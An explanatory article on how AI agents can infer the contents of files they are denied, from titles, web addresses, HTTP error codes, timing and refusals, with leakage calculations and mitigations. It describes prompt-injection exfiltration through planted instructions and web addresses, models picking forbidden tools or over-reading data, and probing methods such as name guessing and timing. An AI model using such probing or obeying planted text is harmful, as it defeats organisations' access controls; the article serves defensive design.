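# What an AI agent can infer about content it is denied, and how listings can be redacted

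## What does an agent see when it is denied access?

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling tools to read files, search document collections or open web pages. Organisations let their agents open some records and not others, as they do with employees. An agent that is not allowed to open a document can still see its title in a folder, its address in search results, or an error message that confirms it exists. From these traces and the documents it is allowed to read, the agent can work out part of what the organisation withheld.

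*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a "protected object" as a data structure that others know exists but can look inside only through the programs that manage it. By that definition, a system can protect a file perfectly even if everyone knows the file exists.

### How a file reaches the model

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes the basic design as a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action and observes the outcome, then repeats these steps until it finishes the task. The model itself only writes text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer first describes each tool and its inputs. When the model needs a file, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software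 then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model either makes another call or gives its answer.

A model's context is everything it can read at a given moment (the user's request, the tool descriptions, its own earlier calls and their results). Its only other source of information is its training. When a system denies an agent a file, the agent therefore sees only the text that the surrounding software places in the context.

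Some of that text comes from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages close to the question and gives them to the model, which uses them to answer. AI assistants for office work, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, use this method. Other text comes from outside services, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard with one request for listing the tools a service offers and another for calling one of them.

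Many tool results are listings, which name several resources at once, such as a directory, a page of search results, a set of open browser tabs or the list of available tools. A listing consists mostly of metadata, which is what the system records about a resource, including its title, address, size, date, owner and confidentiality label. Content is the text or other data inside the resource.

Suppose an agent works for a finance analyst at a company with eight sites. It has to go through a folder of twelve files, but it has permission to read only ten. The other two are "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3.docx" and "Board minutes 14 May.docx". The analyst, who has read neither, thinks there is a 10% chance that one site will close and that each site is equally likely, so the estimated chance that Leeds will close is 1.25%. The agent calls the tool that lists the folder, and the tool returns twelve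 lines.

### Where an access check can sit

An access check compares a request with the permissions of a principal, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the entity to which a system grants authorisations. With agents, the principal may be a user, an agent with its own account, or an agent acting for a user, and the result can depend on which of these identities the system looks up.

The obvious place to check access is the service that holds the data, here the company's file server. The MCP specification requires servers to implement access controls. It also advises the agent's software to give the model any errors from running a tool, so that the model can correct its request and try again. A refusal can therefore end up in the model's context, where the model can reason from it.

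A company can also put a gateway between its agents and its services. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built one for MCP. Each agent carries a signed token with its role, and the gateway lists only the tools that role permits. It checks again when a call arrives, because a model can name a tool that was not listed, by inventing the name or taking it from text an attacker wrote.

The agent's own software is a third place where access may be denied. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, applies rules that the user or the employer writes. A rule against a whole tool removes that tool from the context, so the model never sees it, while a rule against certain uses of a tool leaves it in view and blocks the matching calls. A rule against reading a file stops the built-in reading tools and familiar commands that name the file, but not a Python script that opens the file on its own.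 To block such a script, the user has to turn on the sandbox. The University of Vermont's guide to these settings notes that the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox's restrictions whatever the command does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) takes the kernel as its model of a proper check, since hardware isolates it from the programs whose access it controls.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission at one boundary does not imply permission at the next. An agent may be allowed to read a record but not to send it to an outside service or to share a draft with a second agent for review. They also distinguish the tools an agent has from the actions it is authorized to take. For example, having a file-reading tool does not authorize an agent to read the board minutes.

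An instruction in the prompt, such as "Do not open the board minutes", doesn't act at any of these places. It makes the model less likely to make the call but has no effect once the call has been made. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where written instructions influence what the model attempts but only the software controls which calls go through.

Telling a model not to use certain tools does not reliably stop it from choosing them. Uppala gave three small or mid-sized models a list of the tools they were allowed to use, forbade all others, and set them 200 tasks written to tempt them to use forbidden tools. The models still chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of the tasks, depending on the model. When the gateway filtered the list, the rate was necessarily zero. The test was harsh because the models had to pick a tool even if they would otherwise have declined. The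 rates are a poor guide to everyday work, but they show that obedience varies a good deal from one model to another.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without an attacker. In each of its 1,182 cases, an agent had a harmless task and access to more personal data than the task required. The study counted how often agents fetched the extra data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 48% of cases, and in 36% when a standing instruction told it to take only what the task needed. Five agents received that instruction, and each still read more than half as much extra data as before. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better, but they could still fail to follow the instruction.

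### Existence, name, other metadata and content

An agent can learn that a resource exists, what it is called, what other metadata it has, and what it contains. Access rules can control each of these separately, but ordinary permissions often control only the content.

In the analyst's folder, knowledge of existence means knowing that there are twelve files and not ten. An agent can learn this from an error message or from an entry that marks a file as withheld without naming it. The name reveals more, but how much more depends on the file. "Board minutes 14 May" reveals only that a board met that day. "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3" contains an action, a place and a time, so the title alone gives a reader the main news. Other metadata could show who owns the plan and when somebody last changed it. The content would show how many jobs the plan would cut and whether anyone has approved it.

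A file system treats a file's name as metadata, which the permission to read the file does not cover. Listing a folder and opening a file are separate operations, so a system can restrict opening more tightly than listing. Microsoft's Directory Services Team (2011), in *Using ABE with DFS*, illustrates the default behaviour of a Windows file server with an example in which Alice, Bob and Cindy each have a private folder on the same shared drive. None of them can open the others' folders, but they can all see all three folder names. A Windows feature called access-based enumeration hides items from people who have no permission for them, but an administrator has to switch it on. According to Microsoft's *Enable access-based enumeration on a namespace*, it is off by default for DFS namespaces, which present shared folders as a single tree, and hiding the files and folders inside each shared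 folder requires a separate setting.

Cloud storage can work the same way. When Google (2025) introduced folders with limited access in Google Drive, it said that people with general access to the surrounding drive would see such a folder but be unable to open it. The University of Michigan, in its guide *Google: Limited Access Folders in My Drive and Shared Drives*, adds that the folder's name is always visible to those people and that the feature does not exist for single files, so anyone who wants to restrict one file has to move it into a subfolder with limited access. That would be an improvement for the downsizing plan, provided the subfolder doesn't have a revealing name such as "Leeds closure".

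Visible names let people ask a document's owner for access and help colleagues avoid creating a second folder for the same purpose. But researchers disagree on whether a visible name counts as a disclosure. In *PrivacyPeek*, an agent can list a protected file and view its confidentiality label without affecting its score, which changes only when private data from inside the file enters the context. Lahjouji and Colaco treat leaked structure and metadata as a disclosure in its own right. Their main case is the database, where table and column names show what an organisation records about people even if no row is returned. *PrivacyPeek*'s narrower rule makes sense for a benchmark about excessive reading, since an agent has to look at a list to choose from it. But in the analyst's folder, the same rule would give a perfect score to an agent that had just learned of a downsizing plan for Leeds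 from the listing.

### Why agents change an old problem

People have always seen names of files they could not open, but someone looking for a travel budget in a crowded folder may never notice the other names. An agent's software places the whole listing in the context, and the model processes every line, including those irrelevant to the task.

The model also has wide background knowledge. For example, it can use its general knowledge of how companies cut jobs to connect a plan for the third quarter with a board meeting in May, and both with an unexplained drop in a budget it was allowed to open. A human analyst could make the same connections, but would need a reason to look for them.

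Zhang and colleagues warn that surplus data in the context can influence an agent's later reasoning and appear in a database entry or in the reply to a later question. They tested whether it appeared in later replies by cutting off the agents' tools at the end of each task and asking about a protected fact. The ten agents disclosed the fact in 17% to 58% of cases. In 13% of cases, on average, the agent gave the protected fact even though the researchers had found no surplus data in the tool results. The agents may have inferred it from permitted material or guessed correctly, and the experiment does not show which.

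Removing access afterwards does not undo the damage either, because a stored result can outlast the permission under which the agent obtained it, as Zhou and Zhang observe. The risk is greater when an agent's memory persists between sessions, because what it writes down while working for one user can surface later in its work for another, as Lahjouji and Colaco note.

Finally, an agent can disclose a denied file's title in what it writes for other people. Suppose the analyst's agent ends its summary by noting that it could not open two of the files, one of them a downsizing plan for Leeds. Readers should know that the work is incomplete, but the note also reveals the title to everyone who receives the summary, including people who have never had access to the folder. The analyst may not notice in time, because people watch fewer of an agent's steps as it takes more of them on its own.

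### Honest agents, curious users and planted text

In the conscientious summary example, nobody was trying to find anything out. This may be the most common way metadata leaks. Lahjouji and Colaco match each kind of disclosure with the attacks that typically cause it. They find no main attack for metadata, which leaks mainly through the agent's own queries and through error messages. An honest agent will often comply if told plainly not to mention files it could not open, though no instruction is fully reliable.

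A curious user is harder to deal with. Security researchers call a party "honest but curious" if it follows the rules while trying to learn more than it should. Lahjouji and Colaco use the term for providers of data and tools, but it applies equally well to an employee using a chat window. The analyst might ask which sites look exposed in the third quarter, and why. If the agent has exactly the analyst's permissions, it sees only listings the analyst could also have retrieved, so it adds only persistence and inference. If it uses an account with broader permissions, its answer can draw on names and documents the analyst could not have reached. This is one argument for least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs.

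The agent may also be following instructions from an attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a shared document. The model receives the planted text in the same context as its user's request and may act on it. For example, one of the ten readable files in the analyst's folder could contain an instruction to send a list of the folder's contents to an outside address. The attacker doesn't need access to the folder, only a way to get a document into it.

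This possibility is the main reason why *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) argues against making the model that performs the task responsible for its own security, and proposes a separate component to decide on access. If planted text has taken over the model, the model can no longer be relied on to protect confidential files. A separate check can still block the agent from opening the downsizing plan, and another can block it from sending anything outside the company. But if only opening files is checked, the agent can still send the plan's title, which is already in its context.

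## How much do titles, web addresses and other metadata give away?

The Leeds title gives away the plan's main news, but few titles reveal as much. A listing usually has several other fields, and a reader can learn something from most of them.

### File listings

People choose titles so that colleagues can find a document, so the title is usually the most informative field in a listing. Besides the subject, it often shows how far the work has got. If the file in the analyst's folder were named "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3 v7 for signature.docx", the agent could infer that the plan had gone through several drafts and that a decision was close.

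A file's folder path names the folders above it, and it can reveal what a carefully chosen title hides. A personnel manager might call a file "Notes.docx" but save it under "Restructuring/Leeds". The path may also name folders that the agent has no permission to list.

Many systems number records in the order people create them. An agent that can read personnel cases 2291 and 2294 can infer that someone opened two more in between, and can tell roughly when from the dates on the two it can read. A sudden jump in the numbers during one month would suggest that something unusual had happened to the workforce.

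A file's size usually reveals little, but an exact size in bytes can identify the file. If a denied file is exactly the same size as a public template for redundancy consultations that the agent has, the two are probably the same document. Dates can link a file to events. If someone last changed the downsizing plan late on 13 May and the board met on 14 May, the plan probably went to the board.

The owner field shows who is working on a matter. Even an untitled spreadsheet suggests dismissals if it belongs to an outside employment lawyer. A sensitivity label, such as "Internal" or "Highly confidential", shows how secret someone has judged a document to be. Companies attach these labels so that software can enforce rules on the files, but visible labels also show a curious reader which files are most worth attention. If eleven files are labelled "Internal" and one called "Q3 notes" is labelled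 "Highly confidential, HR only", the notes probably concern staff.

Thumbnails and preview text, unlike the other fields, are copies of the content. A thumbnail shows the first page, and a model that accepts images may be able to read its heading or recognise a picture, such as a map of the eight sites with Leeds crossed out. A preview reproduces the opening lines, and business documents often open with their conclusion ("We recommend closing the Leeds site by 30 September"). Access rules should treat both as content, because denying access to the file achieves very little if a system stores these copies with the metadata and applies the looser metadata permission to them.

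### Web addresses

A web address begins with a domain name, which identifies the site. The path that follows identifies the page, and many sites build it from the page's title. An internal news page might have the path "/news/leeds-site-to-close-in-september", so a listing that hides the title but keeps the address still reveals the planned closure.

Some web addresses end in a query string, the part after a question mark that passes values to the site. On a search page, these values are usually the search terms. If a manager's open browser tabs include a search address ending in "?q=redundancy+pay+leeds", an agent with access to the list of tabs can see what the manager searched for, even if it can't open any of the pages.

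### Leakage in bits

Security researchers measure disclosures in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and identifying one of eight equally likely sites takes three bits. In the analyst's case, the secret is which site will close, if any. It has nine possible values: no closure, with probability 0.9, and the closure of one of the eight sites, with probability 0.0125 each.

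Shannon entropy measures average uncertainty. For each value with probability p, it takes log2(1/p), which is the number of bits an observer would learn on discovering that this value was the true one. It then averages these numbers, weighting each by its probability:

0.9 × log2(1/0.9) + 8 × 0.0125 × log2(80) ≈ 0.14 + 0.63 = 0.77 bits

Shannon leakage is the average fall in this uncertainty when the observer sees the listing. Suppose that a title like the Leeds one appears whenever a site is going to close, always names the right site and never appears otherwise. The listing then settles the question either way. Uncertainty falls to zero, so the leakage is 0.77 bits. (A real plan may come to nothing, so a real title would reveal less about the closure, though it would still reveal the plan.)

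Entropy can be a poor guide to how easily someone could guess a secret. A password that is the factory default half the time and otherwise one of a million equally likely strings has about 11 bits of entropy, yet anyone who tries the default gets in half the time. Min-entropy leakage is therefore based only on the observer's best single guess. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the average chance of guessing right after the observation and the chance before it. Before seeing the folder, the analyst's best guess is that no site will close, which is right 90% of the time. Afterwards the best guess is always right, so the leakage is log2(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits.

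Both figures are averages over everything the listing might have shown, so they can be small even when one outcome reveals a lot. In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) measure the leakage from a single outcome as the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any value of the secret, expressed in bits. On the day the Leeds title appears, the probability that Leeds will close rises from 0.0125 to 1, a factor of 80, so the analyst learns log2(80), or about 6.3 bits.

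This is not visible in the averages because the revealing case is rare. In nine cases out of ten there is no plan, and the absence of a title only confirms what the analyst already believed, which provides 0.15 bits. The 6.3 bits have a weight of only a tenth, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 6.3, which is the Shannon figure of 0.77 again. Saeidian and colleagues show the same effect with two systems that have equal leakage on a standard average measure. Only one of them has an output that gives the secret away completely, and that output occurs a sixth of the time.

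Rare disclosures also become likely when an agent reads many listings. If an agent lists a hundred unrelated folders, each with a 1% chance of containing a title like the Leeds one, it has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

An organisation could therefore set its limit in several ways. Saeidian and colleagues define three guarantees. The first caps the leakage of every possible outcome, the second is weaker and allows exceptions with a small probability, and the third caps only an average. If one exception in ten were allowed, the analyst's folder would meet the second guarantee, because the Leeds title would be the exception. For personnel plans or medical records, a cap on every outcome makes more sense.

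If the company removes the word "Leeds", so that the title reads "Downsizing plan Q3", the analyst knows that a site will close but not which one. The table compares the two titles.

| Leakage in bits | Full title | "Leeds" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average, Shannon | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Average, min-entropy | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| When no site will close | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| When the title appears | 6.3 | 3.3 |

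By the min-entropy measure, the shorter title leaks almost nothing, because it rarely helps the analyst guess the right site. Yet anyone who reads it learns that a closure is coming, which had seemed only 10% likely. The traditional calculation is even more misleading when applied to a single case. The analyst's uncertainty rises from 0.77 bits to 3 bits after reading the shorter title, because eight sites are now equally likely. The calculated leakage is therefore negative, as if the title had made the analyst less informed.

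Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) explain in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* that the calculation goes wrong because it uses the observer's beliefs both to choose a guess and to judge it. Before seeing the listing, the analyst would have guessed that no site would close and rated this guess 90% likely to be right, but in the case that actually occurred it had no chance of being right. Soares and colleagues therefore judge guesses made before and after the observation against the same baseline, the best available knowledge of that particular case. By that standard, the analyst's chance of a correct guess rises from zero to one in eight, so the shorter title does leak information.

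The result also depends on what the observer wants to know. In a framework called g-leakage, on which both papers draw, the person doing the calculation sets a value for each correct guess. A property dealer, for example, might profit only by naming the site that closes. Without the listing, the dealer guesses correctly 1.25% of the time. With the full title, the dealer succeeds whenever there is a closure, which is 10% of the time. That is an eightfold increase, or 3 bits of leakage. Removing "Leeds" from the title brings the average success rate back to 1.25% and the leakage to zero. A trade union that only wants to know whether a closure is coming learns as much from the shorter title as from the full one.

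These calculations need a prior, and few organisations know what their staff already believe. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm, since a closure and a change of canteen supplier could have the same probabilities. The calculations are most useful for comparing two versions of a listing.

### File records in custom GPTs

In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead counted which fields a live service exposed. They studied custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose and publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. The builder can upload up to 20 "knowledge files" for the GPT to consult. Other users can question the GPT, but OpenAI lets only the builder download the files.

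The researchers used records that an automated tool had gathered in July 2024 by searching the store for the 10,000 most common English words. The records covered 651,022 GPTs, of which 154,870 (24%) had knowledge files. For each GPT with knowledge files, the store's reply to a search included the number of files, their types and their identifiers. The page describing a GPT didn't need these fields, but the server sent them anyway and relied on the user's browser to hide them.

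Titles and sizes also leaked through the set-up message that the service sent to the browser at the start of every conversation. This message listed each file's identifier, title, type and size. The researchers captured these messages from 1,466 GPTs. A common kind of title was the default name of pictures from OpenAI's image generator, which consists of a time stamp and the prompt, so anyone who saw it knew when the builder had made the picture and what the builder had asked for.

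Shen and colleagues regard titles as particularly sensitive. They consider the number of files and their types, sizes and identifiers sensitive mainly where the data need strict protection, as patients' records do. That ranking seems right for what each field reveals by itself, but a title can also help someone get the file. The researchers obtained original files from 284 of 296 GPTs that could run code, using a request that named the file and exploited a gap in the access check. OpenAI acknowledged their report, and the service may have changed since.

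The study also shows why metadata is more useful to an observer than a model's own list of its files. The researchers asked the GPTs to list their files and compared the answers with the captured messages. The answers were 84% accurate for GPTs that could run code and 65% accurate for those that couldn't. Some GPTs left files out, and others listed files that didn't exist.

The fault matters more for agents than for people. A person looking at the store saw only the page the browser displayed. An agent that calls a service directly may receive the whole reply in its context, including fields that no page shows. Shen and colleagues therefore advise platforms to remove unneeded data on the server. They also suggest that builders replace file names with random strings, which could work for files that only software reads but would make a shared office folder very hard to use.

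### What a trail of addresses reveals

A series of web addresses can reveal a whole project, not just a single interest. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested how much of a user's request an observer could reconstruct from the sites an agent visited. Here the agent is the one being observed. It runs on the user's own computer, searches the web and writes a report, typically visiting 70 to 140 domains for one request. The observer, such as an internet provider or a company's network administrator, sees the domain names, the times and the amount of data, but not the pages, paths or query strings.

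The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model, five example sequences of web domains with the requests that had produced them, then asked it to reconstruct the requests behind new sequences. In the main test of 20 requests, another model scored how well each reconstruction matched the original, from 0 to 1. The average scores were 0.77 for the kind of task, 0.74 for the kind of source needed and 0.52 for how closely the subjects matched in meaning. GPT-4o usually inferred what sort of help the user wanted but was less often right about the exact subject.

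When the researchers hid 98% of the domains, the reconstructions still scored 0.35 for the kind of task, so a vague guess earns a fair number of points. A score of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the request was recovered. The sample was also small, and two other agents, whose traces revealed less, scored only 0.54 and 0.57.

The comparisons within the study are more informative. When the observer saw full addresses instead of domains alone, the similarity between the reconstructed and original texts rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Much of that gain presumably comes from readable words in paths and query strings. Adding visit times made no consistent difference. Hiding 60% of the domains barely changed the score for inferring the kind of task, which fell clearly only when 10% or fewer remained visible. Removing a few entries from a long list of related addresses therefore protects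 very little, because the remaining ones reveal the same subject.

The researchers also tried to infer personal traits. They had a model write research questions for 35 invented people, each with 32 recorded traits, so that the questions reflected five of that person's traits. The observer typically inferred 6 to 10 traits with a score above 0.7 from the domains visited over three sessions, and 12 to 14 over seven sessions, with a maximum of 19. The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98) and military veteran status (0.90). Most people probably share the same answer on both, so an observer who guessed the most common answer might have done nearly as well. The increase in inferred traits with more sessions is better evidence that the domains were informative.

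An agent that can list a colleague's browser tabs has some advantages over this observer, since it sees full addresses and often page titles. But people visit fewer sites than a research agent does and mix unrelated tasks, so their browsing is harder to interpret.

### Addresses that carry data outward

An address can also carry private data out of an organisation. An agent fetches a page by sending the page's address to the site, and sites commonly log the addresses they receive. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in a document for the agent to load a page or an image from the attacker's site, with private data in the query string. The attacker then reads the data in the site's log. The user may see nothing, because an agent can load an image in the background.

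OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives a document title as one example of what an attacker could extract this way. The downsizing plan's title would easily fit in a web address.

OpenAI considers it an insufficient defence to let agents visit only well-known sites, because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses. A request that starts at a trusted site can therefore end at the attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, which trains people to click through warnings.

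The company's rule, which it described in January 2026, applies to the exact address. A program called a crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent fetches an address on its own, the system checks whether the address is in that record. If it is, the agent may load it. Otherwise the system tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user and asks them to decide. Because the crawler finds addresses independently of a user's conversation, they are unlikely to contain private data from it. An address that an agent has just assembled from the title of a denied file will almost certainly be missing from the record.

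The rule covers only data in the web address. OpenAI says the rule does not make a page's contents trustworthy or keep harmful instructions on the page from reaching an agent.

The Embrace The Red blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the rule a significant improvement but not a complete fix. The security researcher who wrote it had reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023 and later found ways around its first countermeasures, of December 2023. The post warns that developers may fail to apply the check everywhere, and that small amounts of information can still leak. That is enough to reveal some secrets. For example, an attacker who already knows that one of the company's eight sites will close needs only three bits to learn which one.

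## What do refusals and error messages give away?

If the company stops listing denied files, the analyst's agent sees ten lines instead of twelve, but it can still request a file by name. If it requests "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3.docx", the file server's reply may confirm that the file exists, which is an existence disclosure.

Names are often easy to guess. Eight sites, four quarters and five likely words ("downsizing", "closure", "restructuring", "redundancy" and "relocation") make 160 combinations, which an agent can try in minutes. If it has read an old file called "Downsizing plan Hull Q1", it can copy the pattern and try only eight names for the third quarter. Numbered records are even easier to guess. An agent that can read personnel cases 2291 and 2294 only has to request 2292 and 2293. Long random identifiers are practically impossible to guess, but a server's reply can confirm an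 identifier that the agent found in an e-mail.

### 403 and 404

Web servers answer each request with a three-digit status code. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), usually known as RFC 9110, defines these codes. Code 403, "Forbidden", means the server understood the request but refuses it. Code 404, "Not Found", means the server found nothing at that address. If a server sends 403 for denied files and 404 for missing ones, an agent that receives a 403 can infer that the file exists.

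RFC 9110 lets a server answer 404 instead of 403 to hide that a forbidden resource exists, and MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, describes the same option. A 404 for the downsizing plan wouldn't be false, because the code's definition, quoted in API Handyman's *Choosing HTTP status codes Series*, also covers a server that "is not willing to disclose that one exists".

HTTP/1.0, an early version of the standard, let a server send 403 instead of 404 if it didn't want to reveal that it had found nothing, according to the text in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Client Error 4xx*. A later definition, which the blog post *Handling Forbidden RESTful Requests* quotes, lets a server send 404 instead of 403. Either substitution can hide whether a file exists, provided that the server gives the same reply to real and invented names.

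Many developers would return an error that confirms a resource exists. In a Twitter poll by API Handyman, 54% chose 403 (Forbidden) and 24% chose 404 (Not Found) as the code a service should return for a resource that exists but belongs to someone else. The poll is weak evidence of what services do, but some products also return 403 by default. *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources* explains that JFrog's platform for storing software packages, by default, asks anonymous visitors to log in (code 401) and sends 403 to users without permission, so both learn that the resource exists. An administrator has to turn on a setting to send 404 instead.

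GitHub, which hosts software projects in folders called repositories, returns 404 for private repositories to avoid confirming that they exist, according to its *Troubleshooting the REST API*. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a private repository called "leeds-closure". A 404 leaves the estimate at 10%, because GitHub returns 404 whether or not the repository exists. If a server instead used 403 for private repositories and 404 for missing ones, its reply would raise the estimate to 100% or lower it to zero.

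But a 404 is much less useful to someone with a legitimate problem. GitHub's guide lists many possible causes, including an expired access token, a missing permission, an organisation that has blocked the app, and a stray slash at the end of the address. An agent that receives a 404 can't tell whether to correct a typing error, ask for access or give up. It may wrongly tell its user that a file doesn't exist.

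### Why the same code is not enough

Besides its status code, a reply has headers, which are lines of technical information that a browser normally doesn't display. A header can set a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores. A researcher with the username Geolim4 found that GitHub's 404 page set a certain cookie if the repository existed, even if the visitor had no access to it. Anyone who inspected the headers could therefore distinguish a private repository from a missing one. GitHub fixed this by setting the cookie only for public repositories and for private ones that the visitor can access.

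The access check had worked, and the leak came from another part of the reply. Whether an agent could exploit such a fault depends on its tools. A browsing tool may pass only the page's text to the model, but an agent that can run its own commands can also print the headers.

Bitbucket, another hosting service, once returned a 404 for a missing repository but showed a login page, or possibly an access-denied message, for a private one. According to the bug report, anyone could use the difference to look for private repositories. Bitbucket has marked the fault as fixed.

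A service can also reply differently through its website than through its API, the interface that other programs use. GitLab's *Discrepancy between repository API and UI* describes a test on GitLab, a code-hosting service similar to GitHub. The tester added a user to a project as a Guest, a role that did not allow access to the project's repository. When the Guest tried to open the repository, GitLab returned 404 on the website but 403 through the API. A Guest already knows that the project exists, so this test revealed little. But agents commonly work through APIs, so a company that checks only its website may miss the replies that its agents receive.

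Atlassian found a related fault in FeCru, its short name for two tools for browsing and reviewing code. Users without access received a 403 or 404 depending on whether the resource existed. Atlassian's *Wrong HTTP response codes leak information* attributes the leak to the server checking permission before checking whether the resource existed.

The more obvious way for a server to reveal that a file exists is to look for the file before checking permission. It then returns 404 if there is nothing there and 403 only if the file exists, so a 403 confirms the file. Checking permission first avoids the problem if permission depends only on the folder, since the server can refuse real and invented names alike. But if each file has its own permissions, an invented name has none that could cause a refusal, so the request passes the permission check, fails the existence check and produces a 404.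 FeCru may have worked this way. Developers therefore can't rely on changing the order and have to compare the final replies for real and invented names.

The Atlassian employee who reported the fault conceded that the revealing codes seemed to fit the official definitions better. So a developer who follows each code's ordinary meaning can create the leak without making a programming mistake.

### Delays, name collisions and stated reasons

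Even identical replies can reveal whether a file exists if they take different amounts of time. A server may reject an invented name as soon as its search fails, but look up a real file's permissions before refusing. Suppose this extra step takes 15 milliseconds, while network delays make single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. One request for each name would be too few to detect the difference reliably. With 100 requests for each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 30 × √(2/100), or about 4 milliseconds, so a 15-millisecond gap would be easy to detect.

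An agent that can run code can time its own requests, even though a language model has no clock and many tools don't report how long a call took. A server can reduce the difference in response time by doing the same work for real and invented names, or by holding every refusal until a fixed time has passed. Rate limits also help, because the method depends on averaging many requests. GitHub may return a 403 to a user who exceeds its rate limits, so a 403 from GitHub doesn't always confirm that a resource exists.

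An agent can also test for a file by trying to create one, because two files in the same folder normally can't have the same name. If the agent tries to save its own "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3.docx" and the server rejects the name as taken, the agent knows that the plan exists. GitHub's API has an error code, "already_exists", for collisions between things that need a unique name, such as the labels in a project. The message is helpful when the user can see the other label, but the same message about a hidden file would reveal that the file exists. This test is easier to notice than a request to read, because every wrong guess creates a new file.

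This leak is hard to close because the server can't just act as if the hidden file didn't exist. If it accepted the new file under the same name, it could overwrite the plan. If it changed the new name to "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3 (1).docx", the added number would reveal the collision. The company could make the server add a random ending to every new name, or let the agent save files only in its own folder. Some databases accept the duplicate and keep a separate cover entry for people without access. A server can also refuse writes to protected names whether or not the files exist, as Docker does in one of its products.

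The wording of a refusal can reveal more than a file's existence. "Access denied" confirms at most that the file exists, while "Access denied: restricted to the Leeds redundancy team until 30 September" also reveals the subject, the people involved and a date. Companies add such details so that employees know whom to ask for access. Software may also insert the name of the rule that blocked the request into the message, and an administrator who named a rule "Leeds closure, HR only" may not have expected an agent to read it.

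Under HTTP/1.0, a server could already explain a 403 or omit the reason. GitHub explains some refusals without describing the resource. If an access token has too few permissions, the error can be "Resource not accessible by personal access token", and a header lists the permissions the request needs, such as read access to contents. The list depends on the type of request, so it helps a developer correct the token without revealing what is in a particular repository. A company could similarly send the agent a general message and keep the detailed reason in a log for administrators.

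### When the refusal is the answer

Hiding names and reasons does not help if the decision to refuse depends on the secret. Database researchers studied this problem in systems that answer questions about groups of people but must not reveal any one person's data. A program called an auditor checks each new question against the answers it has already given, and refuses if another answer would expose someone.

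Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in *Simulatable auditing* (2005) that refusals themselves can expose people. The journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013). Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, present the paper's example with three secret numbers. Suppose these are three employees' bonuses, in thousands of pounds, and the auditor must not let anyone work out an individual bonus.

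1. The analyst asks for the sum of the three bonuses, and the auditor answers 15. Many combinations add up to 15, so this exposes nobody.
2. The analyst asks for the largest bonus. The auditor looks at the data, sees that the answer is 5, and refuses.
3. The analyst considers what the largest bonus could be. It can't be less than 5, because three smaller numbers could not add up to 15.
4. If it were more than 5, for example 7, the auditor could have answered safely, because the analyst would not have known which employee had the 7.
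5. The largest bonus must therefore be exactly 5, and the only way to reach 15 is for all three employees to have 5.

The refusal has revealed all three bonuses, just as the answer would have done.

Three equal bonuses would be rare, but refusals can also leak information when all the values differ. Suppose the analyst asks for the largest of four different bonuses and the auditor answers 9. The analyst then asks for the largest among the first three employees. If the fourth employee has the 9, the true answer would be lower and would reveal this, so the auditor refuses. The analyst can infer the same thing from the refusal. If the auditor answers 9, the analyst asks about the first two employees, and a refusal identifies the third. If each employee is equally likely to have the largest bonus, this method identifies who has it, and the exact amount, half the time.

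A refusal can also become more informative after a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent anyone from narrowing a number to a range of 1. An analyst asks for the sum of the first two numbers, and the auditor refuses. Only a very low or very high sum would narrow the numbers that far, so both must lie between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The analyst next asks for the sum of the second and third numbers, and the auditor answers 50. This rules out the high range, so the first two numbers lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. The auditor failed because it checked the new question against its earlier answers but not its earlier refusal.

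Kenthapadi and colleagues propose simulatable auditing as a remedy. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only what the asker already knows (the earlier questions and answers, and the new question). It consults the data only after it has decided to answer. The auditor is "simulatable" because anyone with the same information, including the asker, could reproduce its decisions without access to the data. The asker therefore learns nothing about the data from a refusal.

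In the three-bonus example, a simulatable auditor checks whether any three bonuses with the known sum of 15 would make the second answer expose someone's bonus. Three bonuses of 5 would, so the auditor refuses without looking at the real ones. It would also refuse if the bonuses were 2, 6 and 7, although the true answer would then expose nobody. Because the analyst can predict the refusal before asking, it doesn't help them rule out any combination.

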